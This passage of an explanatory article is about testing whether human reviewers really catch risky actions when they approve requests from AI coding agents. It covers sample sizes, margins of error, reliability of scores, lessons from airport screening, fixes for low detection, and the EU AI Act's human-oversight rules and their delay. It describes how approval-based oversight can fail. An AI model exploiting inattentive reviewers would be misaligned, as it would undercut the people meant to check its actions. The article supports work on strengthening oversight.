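Here p is the true detection rate and n is the number of tests. With a true rate of 50% and 30 tests, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. A developer who refuses 15 of the 30 could plausibly have a true detection rate from 32% to 68%.

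| Test requests | Margin at a true rate of 50% | Working weeks at one test a day | Cost at $2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 points | 6 | $60 |
| 100 | 10 points | 20 | $200 |
| 400 | 5 points | 80 | $800 |

For a developer who receives 40 ordinary requests a day, one daily test makes up 2.4% of the total, close to the rate at the airport. The tests would disrupt the developer less if they arrived in a batch with other requests.

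Thirty tests are enough to recognise a very poor reviewer. If someone refuses none of them, their true refusal rate is probably below 10%. But 30 tests are too few to detect gradual change reliably. The difference between two rounds of 30 has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so a fall from 60% to 45% could easily be chance. A team of ten could combine its results, giving 300 tests in total and a margin of error of at most 6 points on the team's average.

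Comparing individuals takes more tests. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. They needed about 100 tests per screener to reach 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect someone's job, and that took 214 tests on average. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test that is k times as long:

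new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

With 30 tests instead of 100, k is 0.3 and reliability falls from 0.7 to 0.41. More than half of the variation in scores would then be due to luck. Reviewers of agents may differ more from one another than trained screeners do, which would make the scores more reliable. Even so, a manager should not rank developers on 30 tests.

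### When detection is low

The pattern of missed tests can suggest what to change.

| What the tests show | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Detection is good early in the day and poor later | Send fewer requests, or hand over to another reviewer |
| People miss more when a request interrupts other work | Use negotiated or scheduled interruption |
| People miss one kind of action | Show more of its effects, or ask someone who knows that system |
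| Different reviewers miss different tests | Add a second reviewer for serious actions |
| Detection is poor throughout | Stop counting approval as a safeguard |

Finding such patterns usually takes a whole team's results. If one developer answers 15 tests in the morning and 15 in the afternoon, the margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about 36 percentage points.

Airports rotate screeners to limit the time they spend looking at images. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU limits screeners to 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes during that period. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which screeners detected fewer of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images after ten minutes when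 workload was high. In other tasks with rare targets, performance often declines within half an hour. These times don't translate directly into a limit for approval requests. Rotation also works less well for software, because a new reviewer may not know the project.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from the output they approve. A developer who needs free disk space today has a reason to say yes, so a colleague responsible for the customer records would be a better second reviewer.

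Sometimes these measures are not enough. In the earlier example of a possible $1,000 mistake, asking was worthwhile only if the reviewer caught at least 20% of errors. A reviewer who refuses only one of 30 test requests almost certainly catches fewer than that. The designer should then plan as if nobody were checking for mistakes, by making backups, removing the agent's access or blocking the action. The agent may still need the person's permission, but the designer should not treat that permission as evidence that the action is safe.

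### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the people in charge must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse what the system produces. Article 14 specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

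A coding agent that frees disk space would not normally count as high-risk. For systems that do, an approval button alone would be weak evidence of effective oversight if reviewers press it without reading the request. Mitchell and colleagues note that governance frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they realistically can. Test requests are one way for an organisation to check whether its reviewers can, though passing them would not by itself prove that the organisation complies with the law.

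Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the rules for high-risk AI built into products will apply from 2 August 2028, and that the delay should give companies time to obtain the technical standards and guidelines they need to comply.
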